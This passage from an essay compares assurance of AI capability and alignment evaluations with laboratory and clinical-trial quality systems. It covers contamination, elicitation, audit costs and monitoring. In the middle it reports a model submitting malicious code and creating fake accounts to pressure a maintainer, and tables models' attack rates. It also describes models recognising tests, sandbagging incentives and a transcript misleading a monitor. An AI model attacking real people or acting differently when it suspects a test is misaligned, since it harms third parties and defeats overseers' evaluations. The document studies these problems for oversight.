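However, OpenAI found that models already knew some of the tasks. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The bad tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, and nobody could tell from the published percentage how large either effect was.

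A procedural audit would have passed a faithful run of this benchmark. The auditor would have confirmed that the run used the stated model and all 500 problems, that the grading program worked as written, and that the total was correct. She could have asked whether anyone had checked for leaked answers, but only if the protocol or the company's procedures required such a check.

### Why a low score may mean very little

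A high score on a dangerous task is fairly good evidence that a model can do it, unless the answers leaked or the model cheated. A low score is much harder to interpret, because the evaluators may not have elicited all that the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable weakness in elicitation "a measurement failure". It cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. GPT-5.5 also did better on long cyber tasks when its harness used compaction, which condenses earlier work so the model can keep working.

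Suppose that before a test, evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. A model without the skill always fails. With weak elicitation, a model that has the skill also fails 80 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill is now:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44 percent

The test result should barely change the evaluators' beliefs. If the elicitation were good enough that a capable model failed only 5 percent of the time, the same failure would reduce the chance that the model is capable to about 5 percent. A quality assurance unit could sign the same statement for both tests.

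The number of attempts matters for similar reasons. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts on average, evaluators who run it ten times have an 82 percent chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of at least one. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate, and that they describe a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget they tried.

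AI evaluators could also borrow the positive control. Before treating a new model's failure as evidence that it lacks a skill, they could run the same tasks and harness with an older model that has already shown that skill elsewhere. If the older model fails too, the test is probably faulty. This check would catch a broken setup with little extra work, but passing it would not prove that the elicitation was strong enough for the new model, which may need different tools.

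### Models that recognise a test

After models acted against real people during its July 2026 cyber exercise, UK AISI investigated whether they would do so again. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

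In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by AISI in October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
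| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so it might behave worse when an attack is easier.

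Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in 2 percent of runs and, when asked afterwards, identified the test's purpose 45 percent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

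Suppose an older and a newer model both attack in 10 percent of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they do. If the older model suspects a test in 10 percent of its runs, it will attack in 9 percent of all runs. If the newer one suspects a test in 80 percent, it will attack in only 2 percent. The newer model would appear far safer, although both would behave the same with real users.

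A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it believed no real people were involved. But Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated during the July incident, when they were real people. AISI sensibly recommends that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

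Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. When AISI reconstructed the July incident with extra evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm a real person. An evaluator could have recorded those answers accurately and still wrongly concluded that the model would not attack.

Other measurements from 2026 suggest that the problem is common. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to fail on purpose by suggesting that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 percent of these samples, compared with none in the versions without that incentive. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and judged that awareness of being tested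 had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behavior. The criticism is fair because readers need the direction and size of the effect to correct for it.

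More realistic tests help. AISI built one that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and based some of the tasks on its own staff's real use of such an agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) reported that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish the test's transcripts from real ones. Newer models may do better, so evaluators would need to repeat that check for each release.

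### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For a test of an existing model, the main assumptions are that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test tasks could not do the real harm, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future models also assume, for example, that weaker warning signs will appear well before a dangerous capability does. Developers would publish the list where that is safe, and outside experts would review it.

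A quality assurance unit could check part of each justification. The last two rows of the table add the problems of leaked answers and test awareness to Barnett and Thiergart's list.

| Assumption | What the unit could check | What an expert would have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team considered every relevant threat | A dated list of threats exists and links each one to a test | Whether the list leaves out a serious threat |
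| A model that fails the tasks could not do the real harm | The cited evidence exists and matches its records | Whether there is another route to the same harm |
| Elicitation was adequate | The logs show the stated tools, budget and attempts; any positive control succeeded | Whether a determined attacker could get more out of the model |
| The model had not seen the answers | The team ran the planned checks for leaks and reported all the results | Whether those checks would have found a leak |
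| The model behaved as it would in ordinary use | The reported number of runs with stated suspicion matches the transcripts | Whether suspicion, stated or not, changed its behavior |

The quality assurance unit could object to a missing justification but would have to accept a poor one. Developers might learn to write bland justifications that satisfy the unit.

Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development if a developer could not adequately justify its assumptions. They think developers may be able to defend some assumptions about misuse by people, but they see no clear way to defend the main assumptions about harm by an AI acting on its own, because the AI might find a route that no human had considered. Taken literally, their rule could stop much current development. A regulator could reject that rule and still require developers to list their assumptions, so that readers could at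 least see where the evidence is weak.

### Whether a certificate would make weak tests look strong

In the BPA dispute, the GLP label had roughly the effect critics of certification fear. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*, FDA and EFSA guidelines limited the agencies' reviews to a few GLP studies and left out nearly 1,000 others. The risk may be greater for AI. A regulator's toxicologists can at least dispute the choice of rat strain, but most readers of a model report can't judge the elicitation and may rely on the quality assurance signature instead.

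The main reply is that nobody can judge a test's validity without trustworthy records, and GLP's critics largely accept this. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009), Myers, vom Saal and colleagues wrote that they had not meant to challenge the rules' original purpose of good record-keeping. Their earlier paper had also supported keeping GLP for industry-funded studies.

Part of the BPA dispute concerned a record of the age of Tyl's control mice. The critics thought the mice had suspiciously heavy prostates, and she answered that prostates grow with age. She later had to correct the age in her published table from 16 weeks to between 16 and 19. The exchange gave both sides a specific fact to check, but it did not end the argument. Vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, took her treatment of the prostate data as further evidence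 that the research was flawed. AI researchers also depend on records. OpenAI used the results of repeated runs to choose which SWE-bench problems to audit, and AISI could study the July incident because it had the full transcripts.

This is a strong argument for keeping and checking records, but a weaker one for giving certified results priority over all other evidence. A regulator could require a certificate before accepting a developer's reassuring result, and still consider evidence of danger regardless of who produced it. If an independent researcher with no quality assurance unit shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, the developer should investigate, even if its own certified test found no such ability.

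## Risk-based quality management in clinical trials as a lighter model

If the 90-day rat study goes well, the drug company can start testing its drug in people under a different set of rules, **Good Clinical Practice** (GCP). This international standard for clinical trials aims to protect participants and make the results reliable. Since about 2013, regulators have moved GCP away from checking every data point and towards looking for errors that could harm a participant or change the result. An AI developer could borrow this approach if GLP-style inspection of every evaluation proved too much work.

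### Monitoring and audit

A large trial may recruit patients at a hundred hospitals, known as **sites**. Staff at each site enter data on forms and send it to the sponsor, which can't check directly whether the entries are right. The sponsor therefore arranges **monitoring**, a form of quality control that continues throughout the trial. Monitors compare the forms with hospital records, confirm that patients consented, and ask staff to correct mistakes. They can't monitor a site where they help run the trial.

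An **audit** is a separate check on whether the sponsor's processes, including its monitoring, are good enough. The auditors must be independent of the trial, so they are closer than monitors to a GLP quality assurance unit. But the FDA's GLP rule requires that unit to inspect every study. The current GCP guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), only covers how sponsors should carry out audits "when performed". Like the FDA under GLP, regulators don't routinely ask for the auditors' reports.

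### The move away from checking everything

Monitors traditionally spent much of their time on **source data verification**, which means comparing each entry on the trial's forms with the original record. *Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* reports that this takes up 46 percent of on-site monitoring time and cites estimates that it accounts for 25 to 40 percent of a trial's total cost.

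In 2013 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, encouraged sponsors to concentrate on the most important risks. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies write shared guidelines, added this approach to its good clinical practice (GCP) guideline, E6, in November 2016. *Monitoring in practice* quotes the revised version, E6(R2), as recommending a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach". The revision also allowed sponsors to monitor a trial entirely from a central office if they could justify it.

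ICH adopted the next revision, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025, and it took effect in the EU on 23 July. The FDA published it on 9 September as guidance that is not legally binding (Federal Register, 2025). A second annex, which covers matters such as remote data collection and the use of ordinary medical records, takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027.

E6(R3) treats the quality of a trial as its fitness for purpose, so the sponsor's quality system has to cover the trial's scientific design as well as its conduct. GLP doesn't cover scientific design.

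### How the method works

Suppose a trial tests whether a drug prevents strokes. The sponsor first identifies the **critical-to-quality factors**, the data and processes that the participants' safety and the main result depend on. These clearly include whether sites record every stroke, but probably not a patient's exact height.

The sponsor then considers what could go wrong with each factor, how likely that is, whether anyone would notice, and how much harm it would do. The OECD suggests nearly the same questions for scheduling GLP inspections. Where it makes sense, the sponsor also sets an **acceptable range** in advance, for example that no more than 5 percent of patients may miss their final examination. If the trial exceeds the limit, the sponsor must find out whether there is a systematic problem and decide what to do about it, but exceeding the limit doesn't invalidate the trial.

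**Central monitoring** means examining the accumulated data from all the sites during the trial. Analysts look for missing values, outliers and numbers that vary suspiciously little. If one site's data look odd, the sponsor can telephone the site, ask for records or send a monitor.

Sponsors can use similar triggers when they sample records. Under the *Study protocol* for a trial of tuberculosis tests in Mozambique and Tanzania, monitors check the records of three to five randomly chosen participants per clinic. If any one participant's records lead to more than five queries, the monitor selects more participants. Under E6(R3), the sponsor should describe important quality problems in the trial report, including any acceptable range the trial exceeded and what the sponsor did in response.

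### Whether lighter monitoring misses more

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors. Only 3.7 percent of entries changed for any reason after staff first made them. In the median trial, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1 percent of entries.

That is a small gain for so much work, but the analysis couldn't separate critical entries from trivial ones, and one percent would be a lot if it included many of the strokes. Sites also added a median of 11.8 percent of adverse events (medical problems during the trial) within a week of an on-site check. Some of these visits may have uncovered events that nobody had entered, although sites would have added some of these events anyway. Most of the authors worked for drug companies, which would save money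 by checking less, and the rest worked for Medidata, which sells trial software.

The randomised ADAMON study gives better evidence. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the study, which assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Extensive monitoring meant checking all the data for every patient, while monitors using the risk-adapted approach concentrated on key data from a sample of patients and usually visited more often if a site had problems. Auditors who didn't know how a site had been monitored then examined the records of 1,618 patients.

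The auditors found at least one major violation for 64 percent of patients under extensive monitoring and 59 percent under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches. They estimated that extensive monitoring could reduce the rate of violations by at most 8.2 percentage points compared with risk-adapted monitoring. Extensive monitoring also took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

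The lighter approach did worse in one respect, the reporting of serious adverse events. Of the events that sites had reported late or not at all, 31 percent were still unreported under risk-adapted monitoring, compared with 18 percent under extensive monitoring. ADAMON also excluded the riskiest trials, because their risk-adapted plans would have been nearly as extensive. It therefore offers little support for light checks on an evaluation that could delay the release of a dangerous model.

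Neither monitoring approach seemed to prevent violations. The share of patients with a major violation ranged from 18 to 99 percent across the 11 trials, and Brosteanu and colleagues partly blamed needlessly complicated or ambiguous protocol rules. Protocols for AI evaluations could have the same problem, since more monitoring won't fix an exclusion rule that two engineers can read differently.

The few other studies mostly support the same conclusion. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review from a network that assesses medical evidence, found only eight studies. It found moderate-certainty evidence that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive monitoring at preventing or catching major problems. In one study, every site had central monitoring and some also had annual visits. Monitors found major problems for 6.4 percent of participants at sites with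 visits and 3.8 percent at sites without them. The visits cost an extra $2 million, and none of the problems missed without them seriously affected safety or the results.

### How statistics can find a dishonest site

A stroke-prevention trial that began in 1989 recruited 7,040 patients at 60 sites. One fraudulent site enrolled 438 of them, most of whom never received the treatments. In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) gave the trial's data to an analyst who didn't know which site was fraudulent. Software ran 838 tests on each site and flagged five sites, with the fraudulent one ranked second. Its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects.

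The site that ranked first did so because it had recruited older and sicker patients, so a high score is a reason to look more closely but can't prove misconduct. The method could have flagged the fraudulent site in May 1991, about a year before the trial's organisers began examining that site's data in detail. The analysis used data the organisers had already cleaned, and several authors worked for the company that made the software.

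A small independent test was also encouraging. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 sites flagged by statistical checks with nine that had scored low on those checks but that local teams thought might have problems. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 flagged sites and at two of the other nine.

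It is harder to show that central monitoring improves the data. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,111 flagged sites that sponsors had investigated, and 83 percent improved. A site counted as improved if its data became more like those of other sites, whether or not they became more accurate. In two older trials without central monitoring, 56 percent of 43 unusual sites also improved. The comparison wasn't randomised, so central monitoring may have had a smaller effect than the difference between 83 and 56 percent suggests.

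### Five acceptable ranges for a virology evaluation

In the virology evaluation described earlier, a model answers 150 questions ten times each. Suppose the team runs the evaluation in ten batches, each containing every question once. Before the first batch, the study director chooses five critical factors and sets a range for each. The ranges here are invented.

| Critical factor | Acceptable range | What happens outside it |
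| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The checkpoint's hash matches the protocol in every attempt | The team stops, finds the cause and repeats the affected attempts |
| Elicitation budget | At least 95 percent of attempts finish before the token limit | The director considers an amendment to raise the limit and start a new set of attempts |
| Tool failures | No more than 2 percent overall, or 5 percent in any batch | An engineer looks for a shared cause, and the team repeats any batch it affected |
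| Grader agreement | A kappa of at least 0.7 between the automated grader and the virologists | The virologists review the disagreements, and the team corrects the grader and regrades all 1,500 answers |
| Excluded runs | No more than 1 percent | Someone outside the team reads every excluded transcript, and the report gives the score with and without them |

A program can compare the logs with most of these ranges every night. Clinical sponsors use central monitoring partly to avoid travelling to hospitals, but an AI developer already has its logs in one place, so the program can check all 1,500 attempts and people need to read only a sample.

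Suppose the search tool reports 22 failures, or 1.5 percent of attempts, which is within the overall limit. However, 18 of them are in batch seven, where the rate is 12 percent. An engineer investigates and finds that the search company was limiting the team's requests that night, and that in another 60 attempts the tool returned blank pages without reporting an error. The 18 recorded failures could have changed the final score by at most 1.2 percentage points, but all 78 affected attempts could have changed it by up to 5.2. The team repeats the batch and reports both results.

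The director should base each range on how much a fault could change the result. If the model answers 600 of the 1,500 questions correctly, its score is 40 percent. Excluding 15 of those correct answers would lower the score only to 39.4 percent, so a limit of 1 percent on exclusions is reasonable. In the simulated-network test with 40 runs, a single run is 2.5 percent of the total, so somebody outside the team should review every exclusion.

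### Comparison with GLP

The lighter model is probably cheaper. In the ADAMON trial, risk-adapted monitoring used less than half the resources of extensive monitoring, though there doesn't seem to be a similar trial comparing full GLP inspections with lighter ones. AI developers might save more than clinical sponsors because software can do much of the checking, but they would still need people to investigate the problems it flags.

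Sponsors also have much more discretion under GCP. For example, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a trial protocol, cites E6(R3) to explain why the trial has no formal external on-site audits. Omitting them is sensible for a minimal-risk trial that uses only routine hospital records and has an independent board overseeing its data. But an AI developer could use the same wording to justify not auditing a test of whether its model could help someone make a bioweapon.

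Central monitoring can detect some frauds that a GLP audit would miss. If LPT's raw data contained invented numbers, for example, a statistician might have noticed that they varied too little. But the method works best when most sites are honest. de Viron and colleagues (2021) warn that it may fail if more than about 20 percent of a trial's data share the same fault. A developer that runs its own evaluation is in effect a trial with one site. Its program can compare batches, but the comparison won't reveal an error if the team used the wrong checkpoint in every batch and the log recorded the right one. Careful forgers may also escape detection. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* points out that invented patient data can look statistically plausible.

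The sponsor of a clinical trial usually wants to catch a hospital that invents data, because the fraud could ruin an expensive trial. In an AI company, the managers who would be told of a problem may themselves want a low score. Risk-based monitoring should therefore work better when a developer checks an outside contractor than when it checks itself.

An outsider may find a GLP study easier to verify, because each one has its own quality assurance statement. Acceptable ranges could make some checks even easier. If the developer deposits the five ranges with an outsider before testing, anyone can later compare them with the reported figures without reading a hazardous transcript. This depends on developers disclosing their plans, and clinical researchers often don't disclose theirs. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the share of trial protocols that said anything about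 monitoring ranged from 13 to 76 percent across several surveys.

### Who decides what is critical

An obvious objection is that the developer writes the list it will be judged by. It could leave out grader agreement, or allow tools to fail in 20 percent of attempts, and then truthfully report that every factor stayed within its range. Even an honest developer may focus on the wrong risks. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* found that, across 43 studies, monitors reported fewer problems in those classified as high risk. Closer regulation of those studies may explain this, but the finding suggests that a risk rating is a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

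GLP also allows some discretion, since the quality assurance unit chooses which phases of a study to inspect. But the unit must check the final report.

In clinical trials, outsiders limit the sponsor's discretion. An independent ethics committee must approve the protocol before the trial begins, and a regulator can later reject the results. AI developers would need a substitute for these checks, such as a standards body that makes the five factors compulsory and sets the loosest limits a developer may use. Developers could add factors or tighten the limits, but would have to publish their reasons for any exception.

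A minimum list still can't include a fault that nobody has thought of. To partly address this, monitors at sites in ADAMON's intermediate-risk trials checked all the data for one randomly chosen patient, looking for systematic errors outside the key data. An AI team could similarly have an auditor read a few complete transcripts from each batch. If the search tool had returned blank pages in 78 of the 150 attempts in batch seven without reporting an error, the program would have raised no alarm. An auditor who read three randomly chosen transcripts from that batch would have had an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one with a blank page.

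These methods can be combined. The team could use acceptable ranges during an evaluation to catch problems while it can still fix them, and a quality assurance unit could check the final report against the logs whenever the developer relies on the result to release a model. The developer would have some freedom in how it monitors the work, but it couldn't exempt an important result from an independent check by deciding that the risk of error was low.

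## Cost and speed when new models are released every few weeks

Independent checks take time, and AI developers work to much shorter schedules than toxicologists. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A 90-day rat study that began on the day of the first release would still have been in its dosing period when the fourth model came out.

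### What GLP costs a laboratory

The best official figures come from FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2023), a notice about the paperwork that the GLP rule requires. The agency estimated that 300 laboratories produce 18,075 study reports a year and spend 291,001 hours on quality assurance records and signed statements, or about 16 hours per study. All the paperwork under the rule, including protocols, final reports and archives, takes about 72 hours per study.

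These numbers are rough. The FDA based them on experience and informal conversations, and its table has nearly four times as many reports as protocols, although every study needs both. Because the numbers cover paperwork, they may leave out much of the time inspectors spend watching the work. The agency was still using the same totals in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk.

FDA's economic analysis, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), valued much of this kind of work at about $86 an hour, so 16 hours would cost about $1,400. According to OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, a repeated-dose toxicity study costs about €316,000, and 16 hours of quality assurance paperwork would add well under 1 percent to that. But a skin irritation test costs only about €2,200, and the same 16 hours would add more than half. Many AI evaluations are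 also short and cheap, so quality assurance could add a large share to their cost.

Other estimates are much higher. EPA assumes that paperwork of all kinds, not just GLP records, generally makes up 35 percent of the cost of a pesticide study. One study director interviewed for *Multi-site comparison of factors influencing progress of African insecticide testing facilities* (Begg, Wright and colleagues, 2021) put the costs of a GLP laboratory 30 percent above those of an ordinary one. That figure presumably includes training, equipment and archives as well as inspections. None of these sources compares the same study done with and without GLP. They don't support a single percentage, but together they suggest that inspectors cost much less than keeping a laboratory in the order GLP requires.

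No one seems to have published a measurement of how many weeks GLP adds to a study. Inspectors do much of their work while the laboratory is still dosing the animals, so the main delay probably comes at the end, when they check the report. Most GLP toxicology studies last three to six months, according to *Preclinical GLP Toxicology Studies*, a page published by the contract laboratory Charles River. The US National Toxicology Program usually doses rats and mice for two years in its long-term studies.

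Setting up the system takes longer than most studies do. *Developing laboratory capacity for Good Laboratory Practice certification* (Begg, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes a Tanzanian insecticide laboratory that needed 47 months to become certified, against the 24 months suggested in WHO's handbook. Establishing the quality assurance unit took 17 months instead of two. The laboratory had to improve its buildings and struggled to find trainers nearby, and the figures include long periods when nobody was working on a task. An AI developer could skip the building work, but it would still have to find or train the auditors.

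### How long evaluators get before a release

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators typically get "days rather than weeks" with a model. The cases they surveyed ranged from no access before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is little public evidence on later releases, though AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November took four days.

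UK AISI's early plans set out three tiers of testing, which it called an ideal it was working towards. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality assurance and reporting. Tests with more manual work would take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests would take several weeks. Even under this plan, checking and writing up the automated tests could take longer than running them.

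A week spent checking the report adds about 8 percent to the length of a 90-day rat study, but it nearly triples the length of a four-day AI evaluation. For a large developer, the delay will probably matter more than the auditors' salaries.

### An illustrative calculation of auditors' hours

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and runs 40 evaluations on each, or 240 in all. Under the full scheme, the quality assurance unit inspects every evaluation three times, for four hours each time. Under the lighter one, it inspects ten shared processes every quarter, for eight hours each, and audits a random 10% of the evaluations, for twelve hours each.

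| | Full scheme | Cheaper scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process inspections | None | 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 hours |
| Inspections or audits of evaluations | 240 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 hours | 24 × 12 = 288 hours |
| Total per year | 2,880 hours | 608 hours |
| Work on evaluations for each release | 480 hours | 48 hours |
| Auditors needed if testing lasts two weeks | 6 | 1 |

If an auditor works 1,800 hours a year, the full scheme needs the equivalent of 1.6 people and the cheaper one about a third of a person. But the work is concentrated in testing periods. An auditor has only 80 working hours in a two-week testing period, so the full scheme needs six people at once, or twelve if testing lasts a week. At $200 an hour, the full scheme costs about $450,000 a year more than the cheaper one. A leading developer could easily afford that, but would have more trouble finding six qualified auditors who are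 free in the same two weeks.

The cheaper scheme is fairly good at finding faults that many evaluations share. If a broken grader affects 20 of a release's 40 evaluations, there is about a 95 percent chance that the four audits include at least one affected evaluation. The scheme is poor at finding isolated mistakes. Nobody from the unit would read the logs of 216 of the year's 240 evaluations, so if six of the 240 each contain a different serious error, there is a 53 percent chance that the 24 audits miss all six.

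Quarterly process inspections also leave long gaps. If an update breaks a harness at a random moment, and releases come at regular intervals unrelated to the inspection dates, there is about a two in three chance that the developer releases at least one model before the next inspection of that harness. The process inspection would then come too late, though an audit of one of the evaluations might still catch the fault.

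### Where AI evaluations are easier to check, and where they are harder

An AI team has automatic logs and can rerun a faulty attempt on the stored checkpoint, often within hours, whereas a laboratory that missed weighing its rats in week six can't go back and do it. An error found late therefore need not ruin an AI evaluation, provided there is still time before the release decision.

A drug company settles on a substance before paying for a 90-day study, but an AI company may produce a new checkpoint a few days before launch. The evaluations it has already completed then accurately describe a model it no longer intends to release.

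Methods also change quickly, and GLP handles new ones slowly. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode*, a paper on an implanted medical device, calls the extra time and money a GLP laboratory needs to show competence in a new test "often prohibitive". Device makers therefore tend to repeat the tests that won approval before. An AI developer that did the same could seriously underestimate its models, because last month's prompts and tools may not bring out what a new model can do.

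Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is to increase the supply of audit providers without lowering their quality. A developer that hired qualified auditors for its own quality assurance unit would leave fewer to work as outside auditors.

### Approving harnesses in advance

The unit could inspect each version of a harness before anyone needs it, using stored test cases with known answers. The launch system would then block any evaluation on an unapproved version. These two checks could replace one of the three four-hour inspections in the full scheme, saving 960 hours a year.

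The net saving depends on how often the software changes. If the developer has ten harnesses, updates each one monthly and spends four hours on each approval, the approvals take 480 hours a year and the net saving is 480 hours. With weekly updates, the approvals take 2,080 hours, more than twice the 960 hours they save. Advance approval therefore makes sense only if the harnesses are fairly stable or a program can do most of the testing.

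Evaluators may also keep using an old harness because approval of a better one takes too long. The score would then be too low, even though the records looked excellent. The unit should have a quick procedure for approving urgent changes, and should review its approvals whenever a substantially more capable model arrives.

### Auditing only what changed between versions

Suppose a new release differs from the last one by two weeks of extra training and a new search tool. The unit could reasonably rely on its earlier inspections of the archive and access rights, and focus on the search tool and the new runs. It couldn't reuse the old scores, because they were measured on the old checkpoint.

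Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Under their proposal, auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in settings. Charnock and colleagues think limited outside access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for a large jump in capability.

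The developer then has an incentive to call every update minor. Even an honest developer can miss a gradual change. If a full audit is required only when a model's score rises by ten points over its predecessor's, five successive releases that each gain four points will never trigger one, although the last scores 20 points above the model the unit originally audited. Each release should be compared with the last fully audited version, and the unit should check the list of changes against the system's own records.

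An unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone outside the company builds new agent software or finds a new way around its safeguards. UK AISI listed both as reasons to test a model again. Comparing two versions of the model would not reveal either.

### Checking during the tests and after the release

The unit can save the most calendar time by working while the tests are running. Auditors could check each day's logs that evening and finish soon after the last run, instead of needing another week. They would also find a wrong setting in time for the team to repeat the runs.

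An auditor who works beside the team for days may be tempted to help fix the problems she finds, which the OECD doesn't allow. When auditors work in parallel with the team, a late change of checkpoint can also waste everyone's time, including theirs. In the full scheme, up to 480 hours of inspections might have to be at least partly repeated.

Some checks could wait until after the release. If a model succeeds in 3 of 40 runs and the threshold is 10, an error in one or two grades wouldn't affect the decision, so the unit could read the transcripts later. It should still verify the checkpoint and the main settings before the release, because a mistake there could make the whole result meaningless. The model report should list the results awaiting an audit and give a date by which the audit will be finished.

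By the time a late audit finishes, the model is already in use. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or tighten its safeguards, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the files. Late audits are therefore a bad idea for dangerous-capability tests of these models. Late audits may also never be finished, because an audit that can no longer delay a release is easy to postpone, and with six releases a year, work on the next model will usually begin within weeks. One remedy would be to bar the developer from releasing its next model until the unit has finished auditing the last one.

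### AI agents as record checkers

Ordinary software can compare hashes, count runs and recompute totals. It should do these checks wherever possible because its mistakes are easier to predict than an AI agent's. AI agents are more useful for checking records written in prose. An agent could find the logs behind each numerical claim in a draft report and flag any mismatches. It could also compare the team's explanation for excluding a run with the run's transcript.

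Agents that check records can create a lot of work for people. Suppose the 240 evaluations generate 120,000 records, of which one in a thousand is wrong. An agent that catches 95 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sound records will find 114 real errors and raise about 1,200 false alarms. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 219 hours to examine them all, which is more than a third of the cheaper scheme's budget. After many false alarms in a row, the person may also stop looking carefully.

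The unit can measure how many errors an agent misses by planting some in copies of old records. If the agent finds all of 59 planted errors, the unit can be 95 percent confident that the agent catches at least 95 percent of errors of that kind. The result is only weak evidence of how well the agent catches kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant, and the unit would have to repeat the test after changing the agent's model or instructions.

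A transcript may also mislead the agent, as one misled Anthropic's monitor, so the agent should compare the transcript with network and server records and should not be able to change any of them. A checker that uses another developer's model might be less likely to share the tested model's faults, but the company would have to send sensitive records outside or host the other model securely.

Agents should not decide whether a deviation matters or whether the evidence supports a claim about risk, because current models are poor judges of research. A person should sign the quality assurance statement and be able to explain which checks the agents ran.

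### When full assurance is worth the time

Twelve hours of inspection at $200 an hour cost $2,400. If one evaluation in a hundred contains an error that would change a decision, and inspection catches half of these errors, inspection pays for itself when these errors would cost more than $480,000 each on average. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the cost of delay. Even so, full inspection seems easy to justify for a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and much harder for a weekly multiple-choice test that affects no decision.

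A developer could fully inspect the six evaluations that matter most to each release, audit about a tenth of the other 34, and keep the quarterly process inspections. In the illustrative calculation, this takes 992 hours a year, about a third of the time needed for the full scheme, and two auditors could cover the evaluations in each two-week period. The developer should choose the six based on how severe and reversible the harm would be. It should also fully inspect any other evaluation with a score close to a threshold, even if that delays the release.

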